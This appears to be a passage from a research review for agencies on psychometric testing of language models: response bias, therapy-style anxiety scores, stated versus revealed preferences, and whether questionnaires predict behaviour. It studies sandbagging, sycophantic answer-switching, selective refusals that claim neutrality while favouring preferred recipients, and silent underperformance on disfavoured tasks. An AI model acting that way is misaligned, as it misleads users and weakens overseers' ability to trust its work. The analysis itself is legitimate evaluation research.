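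Response bias also affected tasks in which the model made choices, so replacing a questionnaire with a decision task is not enough to remove it. In a lottery task, a model that tends to pick option B will look adventurous if B is always the risky bet and cautious if B is always the safe one. The tester has to swap the labels to find out whether the model is responding to the risk or to the label.

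Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the bias is not simply acquiescence, and Meyer and colleagues doubt that it comes from sycophancy. They do not know its cause, but they found it stable within a model, especially across similar questionnaires. This may explain some of the steady profiles that other researchers report. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* describes the construct validity of its profiles as provisional. That caution is sensible, because a stable habit of choosing 4 would help to identify a model without being evidence of its character.

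The 84% figure is easy to misread. It does not mean that 84% of the variation in finished neuroticism scores is error, because reversed statements cancel much of the bias during scoring. The 300-item inventory has 33 ordinary and 27 reversed statements on neuroticism, so only a tenth of the bias, (33 − 27)/60, survives in the average. In the 44-item inventory a quarter survives. Putting those fractions into the researchers' equation gives the share of the variation in finished scores that comes from bias:

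| Neuroticism scale | Share of bias that survives scoring | Variation in finished scores due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 300-item inventory | 10% | about 5% |
| 44-item inventory | 25% | about 25% |
| A scale with no reversed statements | 100% | 84% |

These figures ignore noise and assume that models are equally biased on every questionnaire, which is only roughly true. Even so, the same set of models could get fairly unbiased scores on one questionnaire and almost meaningless scores on another. Unbiased scores may still do little to distinguish the models, since all 56 clustered near the middle of each trait on the balanced inventory.

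The main result also describes open models better than the commercial ones an agency is likely to buy. Half of the models that the researchers put through their full set of checks had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. The ten commercial models showed less bias. They showed as much as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for a separate estimate, and the researchers treat these results as descriptive.

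### Where the two studies disagree

Both teams used the 300-item inventory but reached nearly opposite conclusions about it. Serapio-García and colleagues found internal consistency in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, while Meyer and colleagues found almost none across their models. The main reason is that Serapio-García's team compared the characters a single model can play, while Meyer's team compared different models that had not been assigned a character. A model could portray both a nervous character and a calm one very accurately without being more nervous or calm than other models.

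Meyer and colleagues list the earlier framework among the results that researchers need to re-examine for response bias. Its main findings would probably hold. On a nearly balanced inventory, a preference for high numbers pushes scores on ordinary and reversed items apart, which lowers internal consistency, so it could not have produced values above 0.90. The criticism applies more strongly to studies that used questionnaires with few reversed items.

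The main disagreement is over what the scores show about a model. The evidence supports the claim that capable models can present a consistent character when a prompt describes one. Serapio-García and colleagues go further and write of measuring the personality of language models, which invites readers to treat a score as a property of the product. But their correlations do not show that GPT-4o has a different personality from Flan-PaLM, and Meyer and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that such questionnaires can reveal a difference.

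### Anxiety that came and went with the interviewer

Symptom questionnaires have produced the most dramatic claims. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) cast chatbots as psychotherapy clients. A researcher playing the therapist promised to keep the model "safe, supported and heard" and asked about its early years, relationships and failures. The model then answered many clinical and personality questionnaires while still in the role of client.

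The researchers gave each questionnaire both one question at a time and all at once. The table shows the results for the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21. In people, scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of the mild, moderate and severe ranges.

| Chatbot and setting | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
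| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT's answers looked healthy when the prompt contained the whole questionnaire and anxious when it did not. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on the full questionnaire. Claude mostly refused the role of client and answered that it had no feelings to report.

Khadangi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT and Grok recognised the tests when given them whole and gave healthy answers. That would be social desirability bias, except that the model must first notice the test. But their later experiment shows that recognition alone does not produce healthy answers. In 100 sessions, they gave the GAD-7 one question at a time and asked the model to identify the test, which it always did. The average score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with one who used cognitive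 therapy techniques. It was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and zero with one who declined to engage emotionally, excluding one session in which the model would not answer.

The models named the test at the end of the session, so they may not have recognised it while answering. Either way, the questions were the same, and the interviewer's manner moved the average score from no anxiety to nearly severe anxiety. A score that depends this heavily on the interviewer reflects the conversation more than the model.

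Another result from the study looks very much like a tendency to give the same answer to every question. On a 30-item questionnaire about mystical experiences, Grok 4 Expert scored 150 out of 150 when it saw one question at a time and 0 when it saw them all. It must have given the highest possible answer to every question in the first format and the lowest in the second. The same tendency could produce an extreme score on the GAD-7, because all seven of its questions ask about symptoms and none is reverse-scored.

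The anxiety scores also fail a test of convergent validity, which checks whether measures of related traits agree. Anxiety and neuroticism are closely correlated in people, but all three chatbot families scored fairly low on neuroticism in the same study, including Gemini, whose anxiety scores were severe. The personality inventory and the clinical test at Sandia also gave contradictory results.

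Khadangi and colleagues say that their scores are not diagnoses and that they make no claim about suffering, but their terms suggest more than they found. They call the general phenomenon "synthetic psychopathology" and count themes in the transcripts with an Alignment Trauma Motif Index. The index covers shame and punishment, but also training and constraints, which any accurate description of a chatbot would mention. When the researchers told models to describe themselves in the third person and avoid emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while 99% still mentioned limits or constraints. The total score hardly changed. A model can therefore score high on the trauma index by calmly explaining how developers trained it and what it cannot do.

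The team has better evidence that certain themes recur. Across 525 sessions, models returned to training, evaluation and constraint even when each question began a new conversation, so these themes can appear without a long exchange with a therapist. This shows how chatbots talk about themselves, but it does not show that they have an inner conflict. It matters to anyone running a mental health service because a chatbot that describes its own shame could upset or mislead a vulnerable user.

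### Telling a trait from a way of answering

The easiest check is whether a model's profile stays the same when the way it answers changes. Ordinary and reversed statements should give the same score, and so should a task with its labels swapped. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the rating scale for half the items, which would avoid the need for new statements, but nobody seems to have tried it. To control for social desirability, a tester could make the model choose between equally flattering statements, such as one about being careful and one about being imaginative.

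Researchers can also avoid questionnaires written for people. Meyer and colleagues describe work by Kriegmair and Wulff in which models judge more than 100,000 words. The analysis separates what all the models agree on, each model's general lean towards one end of the scale, and its own reactions to particular words. A pattern in those reactions would be harder to dismiss as response bias, but researchers would still have to interpret it before calling it caution or kindness.

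The most important evidence about what a score measures must come from outside the test, and many studies do not look for it. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, in which personality traits are more stable than symptoms. Checking those profiles against behaviour outside the test was beyond the study's scope.

To test whether an agreeableness score reflects a trait, a tester could rank five models on a balanced questionnaire and predict, before observing their behaviour, that the higher-scoring models will more often give way to a user who insists on a wrong answer. The test should use several prompts, none of which assigns the model a character. The five models would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. If their extraversion scores predicted the order equally well, the questionnaire would still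 not have measured agreeableness.

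## Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

AISI has run an outside check of this kind, using stated preferences instead of a personality questionnaire. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) recorded how five frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then tested whether the models gave better help when a favoured recipient stood to gain. No other government study tests so directly whether a measured disposition predicts behaviour.

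### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices. A shopper may tell a pollster that she prefers local food and then buy mostly imports.

Stated and revealed preferences are harder to tell apart in a language model, because the evidence for both is usually text. If a tester asks whether honesty matters more than privacy, the answer is a stated preference. If the tester describes a doctor's dilemma and has the model pick one of two actions, researchers usually call the result a revealed preference, although the model has only chosen between two longer descriptions and nobody carries out the action. Work the model does for a purpose other than testing, such as answering a user's questions, is better evidence of how it behaves.

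The word "preference" need not imply that a model wants anything. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues hold that language models are not sentient and want nothing, but that training gives them tendencies similar to preferences.

### Why AISI looked at preferences

Slama and colleagues started from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. To sandbag for a goal of its own, a model would have to prefer some outcomes consistently, those preferences would have to affect how well it works without anyone telling it to let them, and it would have to work out when a poor result would help. In many earlier experiments, researchers told the model to underperform, which shows only that it can follow such an instruction. Slama and colleagues tested the first two conditions. If a model's preferences had no effect on its work,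 it could not sandbag because of them, but an effect alone would not amount to sandbagging.

Slama and colleagues first released the study as a preprint in February 2026, and also published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Henry Davidson, one of the preprint's six authors, is not listed on the journal version or on the abstract on AISI's website. In that abstract, Slama and colleagues are more cautious than in the preprint, adding that they did not measure sandbagging directly and that the differences in accuracy they found were under one percentage point. The main findings are the same, and the detailed figures below come from the preprint.

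### Two ways of ranking the recipients

In the first method, the model saw two recipients and had to name the one with the most positive impact on the world. The researchers asked about all 2,556 possible pairs five times, varying the order, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use:

rating = 1500 + 32 × (actual wins − expected wins)

Every recipient started with a rating of 1500, so the expected number of wins was half the comparisons, and the rating amounts to a count of wins. In the second method, the model ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list.

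The two methods gave nearly the same order. The rank correlation, ρ, was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. To check that the models were not using some arbitrary order, the researchers also had them sort the names alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was nearly unrelated to the preferred one.

However, both methods elicit a judgement about the world. A person can believe that a charity does a lot of good without caring whether it gets any money, and a model's ranking may reflect only how favourably its training text describes each recipient.

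### Advice, refusals and correct answers

The researchers tested donation advice by writing messages from an imaginary user who had won $1,000 in a lottery and could not decide between two recipients. In another version, the user had won $100,000 and wanted to split it among 36 recipients. The researchers also measured refusals by counting how many times they had to repeat a request before the model gave a usable answer.

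The third outcome was performance. The user claimed to be in a quiz that would give $1,000 to a named recipient if the model answered correctly. The questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages of text.

The table gives the rank correlation between each model's preferences and each outcome. A positive figure means the model did more for the recipients it ranked higher, by recommending them, refusing less often or answering more accurately. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant. The researchers did not name the models.

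| Model | Advice on pairs | Split of $100,000 | Willingness to advise | Quiz accuracy | Willingness to answer the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | (0.15) | Never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | (−0.10) | (0.23) |

The correlations for advice are very high, but the test was easy, because a model that has just named the recipient with the most positive impact will naturally name the same one when a user asks where to give money. The user with $100,000 also asked for more to go to the more useful recipients. These results are closer to convergent validity, in which two versions of one question agree, than to the prediction of separate behaviour. They still matter to an agency that wants advice from a model, because they show that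 the model's rankings carry over to what it tells the public.

A more surprising result, though further from the original question, is that all five models refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low. They refused disproportionately often when both recipients in a pair ranked low. The size of the effect varied greatly between models. When one recipient's rating was a standard deviation higher, Model A needed about a third of an attempt less to give an answer, while Model D needed 15 to 20 fewer attempts.

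The reasons the models gave for refusing would not have shown a user that they answered more readily about popular recipients than unpopular ones. Model B cited neutrality in 92% of its refusals, and Models C, D and E mostly replied that the decision was a personal one. Someone who asks about an unpopular recipient would therefore get a refusal that sounds even-handed.

Models B and C answered quiz questions more accurately for recipients they ranked higher, Model D answered less accurately for them, and the other two models showed no clear relationship. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence that preferences carry over to performance. On a second set of 3,270 questions, the correlations for B, C and D were 0.38, 0.59 and −0.29, so Model D's reversed result is probably not due to chance.

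A high correlation can come with a tiny effect. Model C's accuracy correlated with its preferences at 0.64, but it rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of recipients by accuracy matches their order by preference, regardless of how much accuracy differs between them. With thousands of questions per recipient, the correlation can be high even when the differences are too small for any user to notice.

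Model D refused more often for its less preferred recipients when asked for advice, but more often for its preferred ones when answering the quiz. Grok 4's behaviour also changed direction between tasks in the risk tests.

### The tests with tools

The researchers also gave the models longer tasks, with access to a command line, Python and web search. The tasks were questions from GAIA, which take a few steps of research, and 16 of the easier hacking puzzles from Cybench. The prompt promised a donation to one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred recipients. No model showed a significant difference between preferred and non-preferred recipients on either set of tasks.

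This null result is weak evidence, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge. Each model made 2,650 attempts on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. If a model succeeded 80% of the time and the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between preferred and unpreferred recipients would be about ±3 percentage points for GAIA and ±5.5 for Cybench. The models attempted the same tasks for every recipient, which narrows the margins somewhat, but an effect the size of Model C's 0.6 points would probably still have gone undetected.

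Success rates may also miss changes in effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, models' persistence depends on who receives the money. This need not contradict AISI's result, since a model could persist longer for one recipient and still solve the same number of tasks. But it is a reason not to treat that result as proof that preferences don't affect agents.

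### Preferences offered as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested the link between preferences and effort in more detail. The researchers offered each of seven models its preferred outcomes as a reward for good writing. The models included DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but none of the most expensive frontier models.

They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three domains, an outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives every outcome a utility, *u*, a number for how strongly the language model favours it. In its standard form, the probability of choosing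 outcome *i* over outcome *j* is:

P(*i* over *j*) = Φ((*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*) / √(*σᵢ*² + *σⱼ*²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and each *σ* measures how much the appeal of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. The probability is one half when the two utilities are equal and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows.

The researchers held back 5% of the pairs to check the fit, then used the utilities to predict the models' choices on them. The average accuracy across the 28 combinations of model and domain was 94.4%, and the lowest was 88.9%. Some choices are easy to predict, because almost any sensible respondent will choose saving 1,000 people over saving one. But the policy options involve no such numbers, and the predictions were still right 92% of the time, so the models' choices were coherent even without quantities to compare.

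The models next had to write an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The researchers collected 8,400 pairs of texts whose prompts differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text in each pair was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

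The judges called more than half of these pairs a tie. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% range of 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes 50%. That text had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

Three further experiments used the same kinds of task and the same judging, to see whether anything could change the quality of the writing.

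| What differed between the two prompts | Share of wins for the first | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against unpreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make the greatest possible effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The failure of the incentives is much more informative than AISI's null result on long tasks, because the models wrote better when the prompt simply told them to try harder, and the judges could tell the difference. A preferred outcome might still have a small effect, but the upper end of its range is 3.6 points above an even split, compared with 26.8 points for telling the models to try harder.

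The judges were better at detecting some improvements than others. The appeal to effort made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. In translation, where extra length helps little, the appeal worked reliably for only four of the seven models. If a preferred outcome made a translation slightly more faithful, the judges might well have missed it.

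### How a consistent preference can have no effect

Consistency and influence are separate quantities. Suppose that the quality of a model's work depends on the utility, *u*, of the outcome it would bring about:

quality = *a* + *b* × *u* + chance

The 0.944 accuracy shows that *u* is well measured. It is not evidence about *b*, the change in quality for each unit of utility, which could be zero. Measuring *u* better would only make it easier to see that *b* is small.

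A professional translator may have firm and stable opinions about which charities deserve support, but translate equally well for all of them because doing the job properly is a habit. Training could have a similar effect on a language model. If a prompt asks the model to choose between two outcomes, its whole task is to compare them. But if it is writing an essay for a sponsor, the sponsor's cause is irrelevant to what makes the essay good, and post-training has rewarded the model for writing well regardless of who benefits.

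Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects in their study. Training to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect the model's work, or the rankings may be associations picked up from text, with no drive behind them. The difference matters for safety because suppressed preferences could reappear in a model with weaker helpfulness training, or in a task where it is unclear what being helpful requires. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but comparing versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training might.

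Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable where the danger is a model that secretly works less hard for people or causes it ranks low, but it does not follow where the model's task is to choose between them. Many of the rankings they found placed some nationalities above others, and AISI's results suggest that a model asked to recommend applicants for a grant would apply such a ranking. An agency should therefore worry more about a biased preference in a model that sorts applications than in one that translates them.

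### Were the incentives too weak or the tasks too artificial?

Zhou and Ackerman found no tendency for bigger differences in utility to produce bigger differences in quality, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a competition with no prize. These findings count against the objection that the promised outcomes were not attractive enough.

When the researchers split the pairs into ten groups by utility gap, the preferred side won most often, 57.3% of the time, in the group with the largest gaps, which hints that preferences do affect writing quality. With about 390 decided pairs in each group, chance would produce a result that far from 50% in at least one of the ten groups only about 4% of the time. A possible reason is that the models wrote worse for the outcomes they ranked lowest, such as a national ban on abortion, much as they did for harmful outcomes.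 Overall, preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt in the effort experiment, which promised funding for a children's hospital. The appeal to effort easily improved on that prompt, which suggests that the models could have written better.

The researchers also repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on, in case a model needs time to consider what is at stake. The preferred outcomes still had no effect.

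The objection that the competitions were artificial is harder to dismiss. No sponsor existed, and a model may treat such a promise as an irrelevant detail. The prompts also told it to focus solely on the topic, which it could have taken as an instruction to disregard the prize. Zhou and Ackerman can point out that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the writing worse, so the models were not simply ignoring that part of the text. But this does not show that they took the promise seriously, because a mention of something harmful could trigger habits of caution from post-training even if the models treated the whole competition as fiction.

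The results for harmful outcomes also complicate the idea that preferences must drive any underperformance. The utility rankings did not predict how hard a model would work, yet the models did worse work for causes that developers had probably trained them to avoid. After the researchers removed the refusals, the remaining responses looked like ordinary attempts at the task, only worse, so a user would have had no warning.

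AISI's experiments have similar limits. Slama and colleagues note that the models may have recognised the prompts as research, although it is unclear how that would have changed the results. The experiments also measured preferences with multiple-choice questions, and models do not always behave the same way in open conversation. The experiments showed only correlations. A model's training text may mention the recipients it ranks highly more often, which could affect its answers independently of its preferences.

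### What a forced choice hides

Slama and colleagues had difficulty getting models to rank their preferences. They acknowledged in their prompts that preferences are subjective but asked for a reasonable choice anyway, supplied the opening words of the model's answer, and repeated the question up to 100 times. In the analysis of refusals to give donation advice, Model D still gave no usable answer after 100 attempts for 37% of its queries. A ranking obtained under this much pressure may suggest firmer preferences than an ordinary user would encounter.

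Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much it matters whether a model is forced to pick a side, using 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values was more important. To measure revealed preferences, they presented 3,000 dilemmas, each with two actions that favoured different values. Sometimes the model had to pick a side, and sometimes it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

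| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher: for Llama 3.1 405B, ρ rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model's stated values can appear to match its behaviour or not, depending on which answers the tester allows. The match is closer when the model can give neutral answers, because the researchers leave those answers out of the ranking. A model that is nearly indifferent between creativity and adaptability then doesn't have to rank one above the other, so only its clearer preferences count.

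The third arrangement leaves too few decisions to produce a ranking. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. If a model gives a neutral answer to 90% of them, only 12 pairs have a winner, and 12 results cannot put 16 values in order. When the models compared values in the abstract, they gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A correlation near zero here does not mean that a model acts against its values, because most of its answers were "it depends", which a ranking cannot represent.

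An agency would learn more from the neutral answers than from a forced ranking. If a model replies "Depends" to nine questions in ten, the agency should vary the details of realistic cases to find out what the answer depends on.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models act more consistently with their stated rankings by putting each model's own ranking into its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models they tested. An agency therefore cannot assume that a model will follow a list of 16 priorities in its system prompt.

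### Working backwards from decisions

A tester can also infer a model's priorities from its decisions rather than from its stated ranking. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a Microsoft study from May 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely it thinks each possible state of affairs is and what it would decide. They then find the set of penalties for possible outcomes that best explains the decisions, given those probabilities.

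Suppose that a model helps a clinic decide which patients to send for further tests. It should refer a patient when the expected cost of missing an illness exceeds the expected cost of a needless referral:

*p* × cost of a missed illness > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless referral

If the model recommends a referral whenever it puts the probability of illness above 20%, its decisions imply that a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless referral. The clinic could also ask the model for this ratio directly. If the model answered "ten to one", its stated preference would poorly predict the referrals it recommends.

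A model might refer too few patients because it gives little weight to a missed illness, or because it underestimates how likely illness is. Unlike a simple count of decisions, the method distinguishes these two causes. The clinic would correct the first by changing the instructions about how much each kind of error matters, and the second by giving the model better medical information. Sun and colleagues similarly separated a model's appetite for risk from its perception of danger.

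Trhlik and colleagues found that models' choices shift with the kind of document they are writing. A clinic that estimated the ratio from short multiple-choice cases would therefore have to check it again on full patient records before relying on it.

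## Whether personality scores predict behaviour

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a separate outcome measured later or elsewhere. A clinic tests it by checking a ratio from short multiple-choice cases against full patient records. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, *r*, between the score and the outcome, which is called the criterion. For a personality score, the criterion has to be something the model does, such as how often it gives in to a user, not its answers to another questionnaire.

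Even in people, personality scores predict behaviour only weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. A stated intention to do a particular thing is a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.47 in a 2001 meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner.

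To see what these figures mean, suppose you pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher score will also show more of the behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is:

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

This comes to 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and 66% for 0.47. A questionnaire given to a chatbot could therefore predict behaviour as well as one given to a person and still be a poor basis for approving a model.

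### Asking about the behaviour itself

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that models' Big Five scores did not predict their choices in other tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues thought the questions might have been too general, or the link might have disappeared because the models answered the questionnaire in one conversation and did the task in another. They tested both explanations on 11 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven open models.

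The study used the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, people form an intention from their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control over the act, and this intention leads to the act. The Big Five Inventory asks whether the respondent is cautious in general, whereas the other questionnaire asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

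The models did four tasks.

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some bring rewards and others penalties.
- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again. The score is how often it switches.
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews each answer and states its confidence again.
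- **Implicit bias:** the model takes a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly it links groups of people with stereotypes.

The researchers wrote two rules for each task, such as "judge independently" and "defer when uncertain". The questionnaire covered one rule at a time, and the behaviour score measured how closely the model then followed that rule. No prompt told the model to act in line with its questionnaire answers. Each model produced 54 observations per task, from every combination of three temperatures, three random seeds, three system prompts and two rules.

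| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | Near zero |

Answers to specific questions asked in the same conversation had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across the first three tasks. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. Only three of their 88 correlations were statistically significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

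The 0.40 that Kocielnik and colleagues describe as human-level is only loosely comparable to the human figures. Those figures show whether people who score higher also act differently, while the model figures compare 54 runs of one model, which is more like questioning one person on 54 different days. The table also shows whichever part of the questionnaire predicted behaviour best. For sycophancy and risk-taking, the parts that the researchers had chosen on theoretical grounds reached only 0.19 and 0.14.

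Correlations varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. In the same conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation (0.75) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest (−0.53). A buyer therefore cannot assume that a questionnaire that works for one of a company's models will work for another. In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) still had clearly positive correlations. Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

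The team also used 30 written personas to try to give the models a more definite character. The personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the link between self-description and behaviour in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation between the two, measured in separate conversations, fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a persona may therefore make the chatbot's self-descriptions more consistent without making them more accurate.

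### A questionnaire can change what it predicts

A questionnaire can influence a model's behaviour later in the same conversation, as well as its later answers. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour by comparing how models behaved after different questionnaires with how they behaved in a fresh conversation. The table gives averages across the models.

| What came before the task | Cards turned over | Answers switched under pressure |
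|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9 | 55% |
| Big Five Inventory | 13.2 | 17% |
| Questions about being cautious, or judging independently | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questions about seeking gains, or deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |

Asking a model whether it intended to judge independently stopped it from giving in and switching its answers. Its stated intention then matched its behaviour, largely because the question had changed the behaviour. Even completing the Big Five Inventory, which mentions neither task, made the models take more risks in the card task and switch their answers much less often.

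A tester who gave a questionnaire and then a sycophancy test in the same conversation could therefore record a sycophancy rate of 17%, or even zero, for models that give way more than half the time without the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that substituting self-reports for behavioural tests may produce "misleading safety certifications". They recommend using separate conversations, which are also closer to ordinary use.

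A model's answers were most likely to predict its behaviour when the questions named the behaviour, the answers were still in the conversation, or the behaviour depended little on what came before it. Only the third condition helps an agency that wants to test a model once and use it elsewhere. But the agency would have to run the behavioural task in several contexts to find out whether the behaviour is stable, which would already measure what the questionnaire was supposed to predict.

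### The reversed result on implicit bias

On the implicit bias task, the correlation was strongly negative in both arrangements. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret this to mean that models with stronger self-reported intentions to avoid bias give more stereotyped answers. They compare this to how people's efforts to suppress a prejudice can backfire, and suggest that safety training changes a model's statements about bias more than its underlying associations.

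A simpler explanation is how the task was scored. Its two rules were to categorise without bias and to answer quickly and intuitively, and a stereotyped answer counts as breaking the unbiased rule but following the intuitive one. A model that gives equally stereotyped answers every time will therefore score low on the unbiased rule and high on the intuitive rule. If it also says, as most chatbots would, that it intends to follow the unbiased rule more than the intuitive one, the correlation will be strongly negative even though its behaviour never changed.

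The study's own checks support this explanation. The models' bias scores barely changed between the two rules. When the researchers compared matched runs under the two rules using the raw bias scores, the correlation was only 0.16. The practical warning still holds, because a model may give stereotyped answers despite a stated intention to be unbiased, and an auditor who relied on that statement would miss them. But the result is weak evidence that a stronger intention goes with more bias.

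The positive results for honesty and sycophancy have a similar weakness. The observations for each form two clusters, one for each rule, so the correlation mostly reflects a single difference between the rules, and the 54 observations may provide little more evidence than two would. Only the card game showed a gradual relationship, with models that stated slightly stronger intentions following the rule slightly more closely. Its correlation of 0.22 was the smallest of the three, although it rose to 0.46 when matched runs were compared.

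### Changing a trait by prompt

Another way to link personality with behaviour is to assign a model a trait and see what changes. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) did this with five models in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, and ran most of their tests using a public collection of evaluations from AISI. In the system prompt, they described a personality using adjectives from personality research, each preceded by "extremely". For low conscientiousness, the model was told to answer as someone extremely messy, irresponsible, lazy, negligent and careless, among other things.

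The models then took standard multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common false beliefs, and ETHICS covers moral judgement. In a test of sycophancy, the researchers rejected the model's answer and recorded how often it changed that answer. The table gives each model's conscientiousness score without a persona, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its test results before and after the low-conscientiousness prompt.

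| Model | Conscientiousness, no persona | TruthfulQA, % correct | MMLU, % correct | Changed answer when challenged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.05 | 83.2 → 44.4 | 84.6 → 67.8 | 9.5 → 98.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.88 | 71.5 → 43.3 | 77.8 → 69.8 | 79.2 → 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.83 | 49.6 → 50.6 | 63.5 → 58.9 | 91.7 → 83.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.70 | 77.2 → 65.0 | 89.0 → 86.3 | 62.5 → 65.8 |
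| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.37 | 78.1 → 72.9 | 89.4 → 88.3 | 40.5 → 80.7 |

GPT-4.1 changed the most. It lost 39 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 17 on MMLU, and went from rarely abandoning an answer to almost always doing so. Its score for everyday moral judgement on ETHICS fell from 71.4% to 38.7%. Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be better at playing a character, and so more affected by a description of one.

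The other models don't fit that explanation well, since DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick started with higher MMLU scores than GPT-4.1 but changed much less. The paper also states that GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick all lost 20 to 40 points on safety tasks when conscientiousness was low, but its own results show that Llama 4 Maverick lost at most 12 points on any test.

Low agreeableness had a more uniform effect. It cut everyday moral judgement scores by 20 to 32 points in all five models, while most of them lost little on MMLU. However, the adjectives for this persona included "immoral" and "dishonest", so the prompt was close to an instruction to give wrong answers on a test of morality. Similarly, the low-conscientiousness prompt was an instruction to be careless, which would lead to mistakes. These results show that models follow such instructions well enough to do badly on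 unrelated questions, which matters because a hostile or badly written system prompt could have the same effect.

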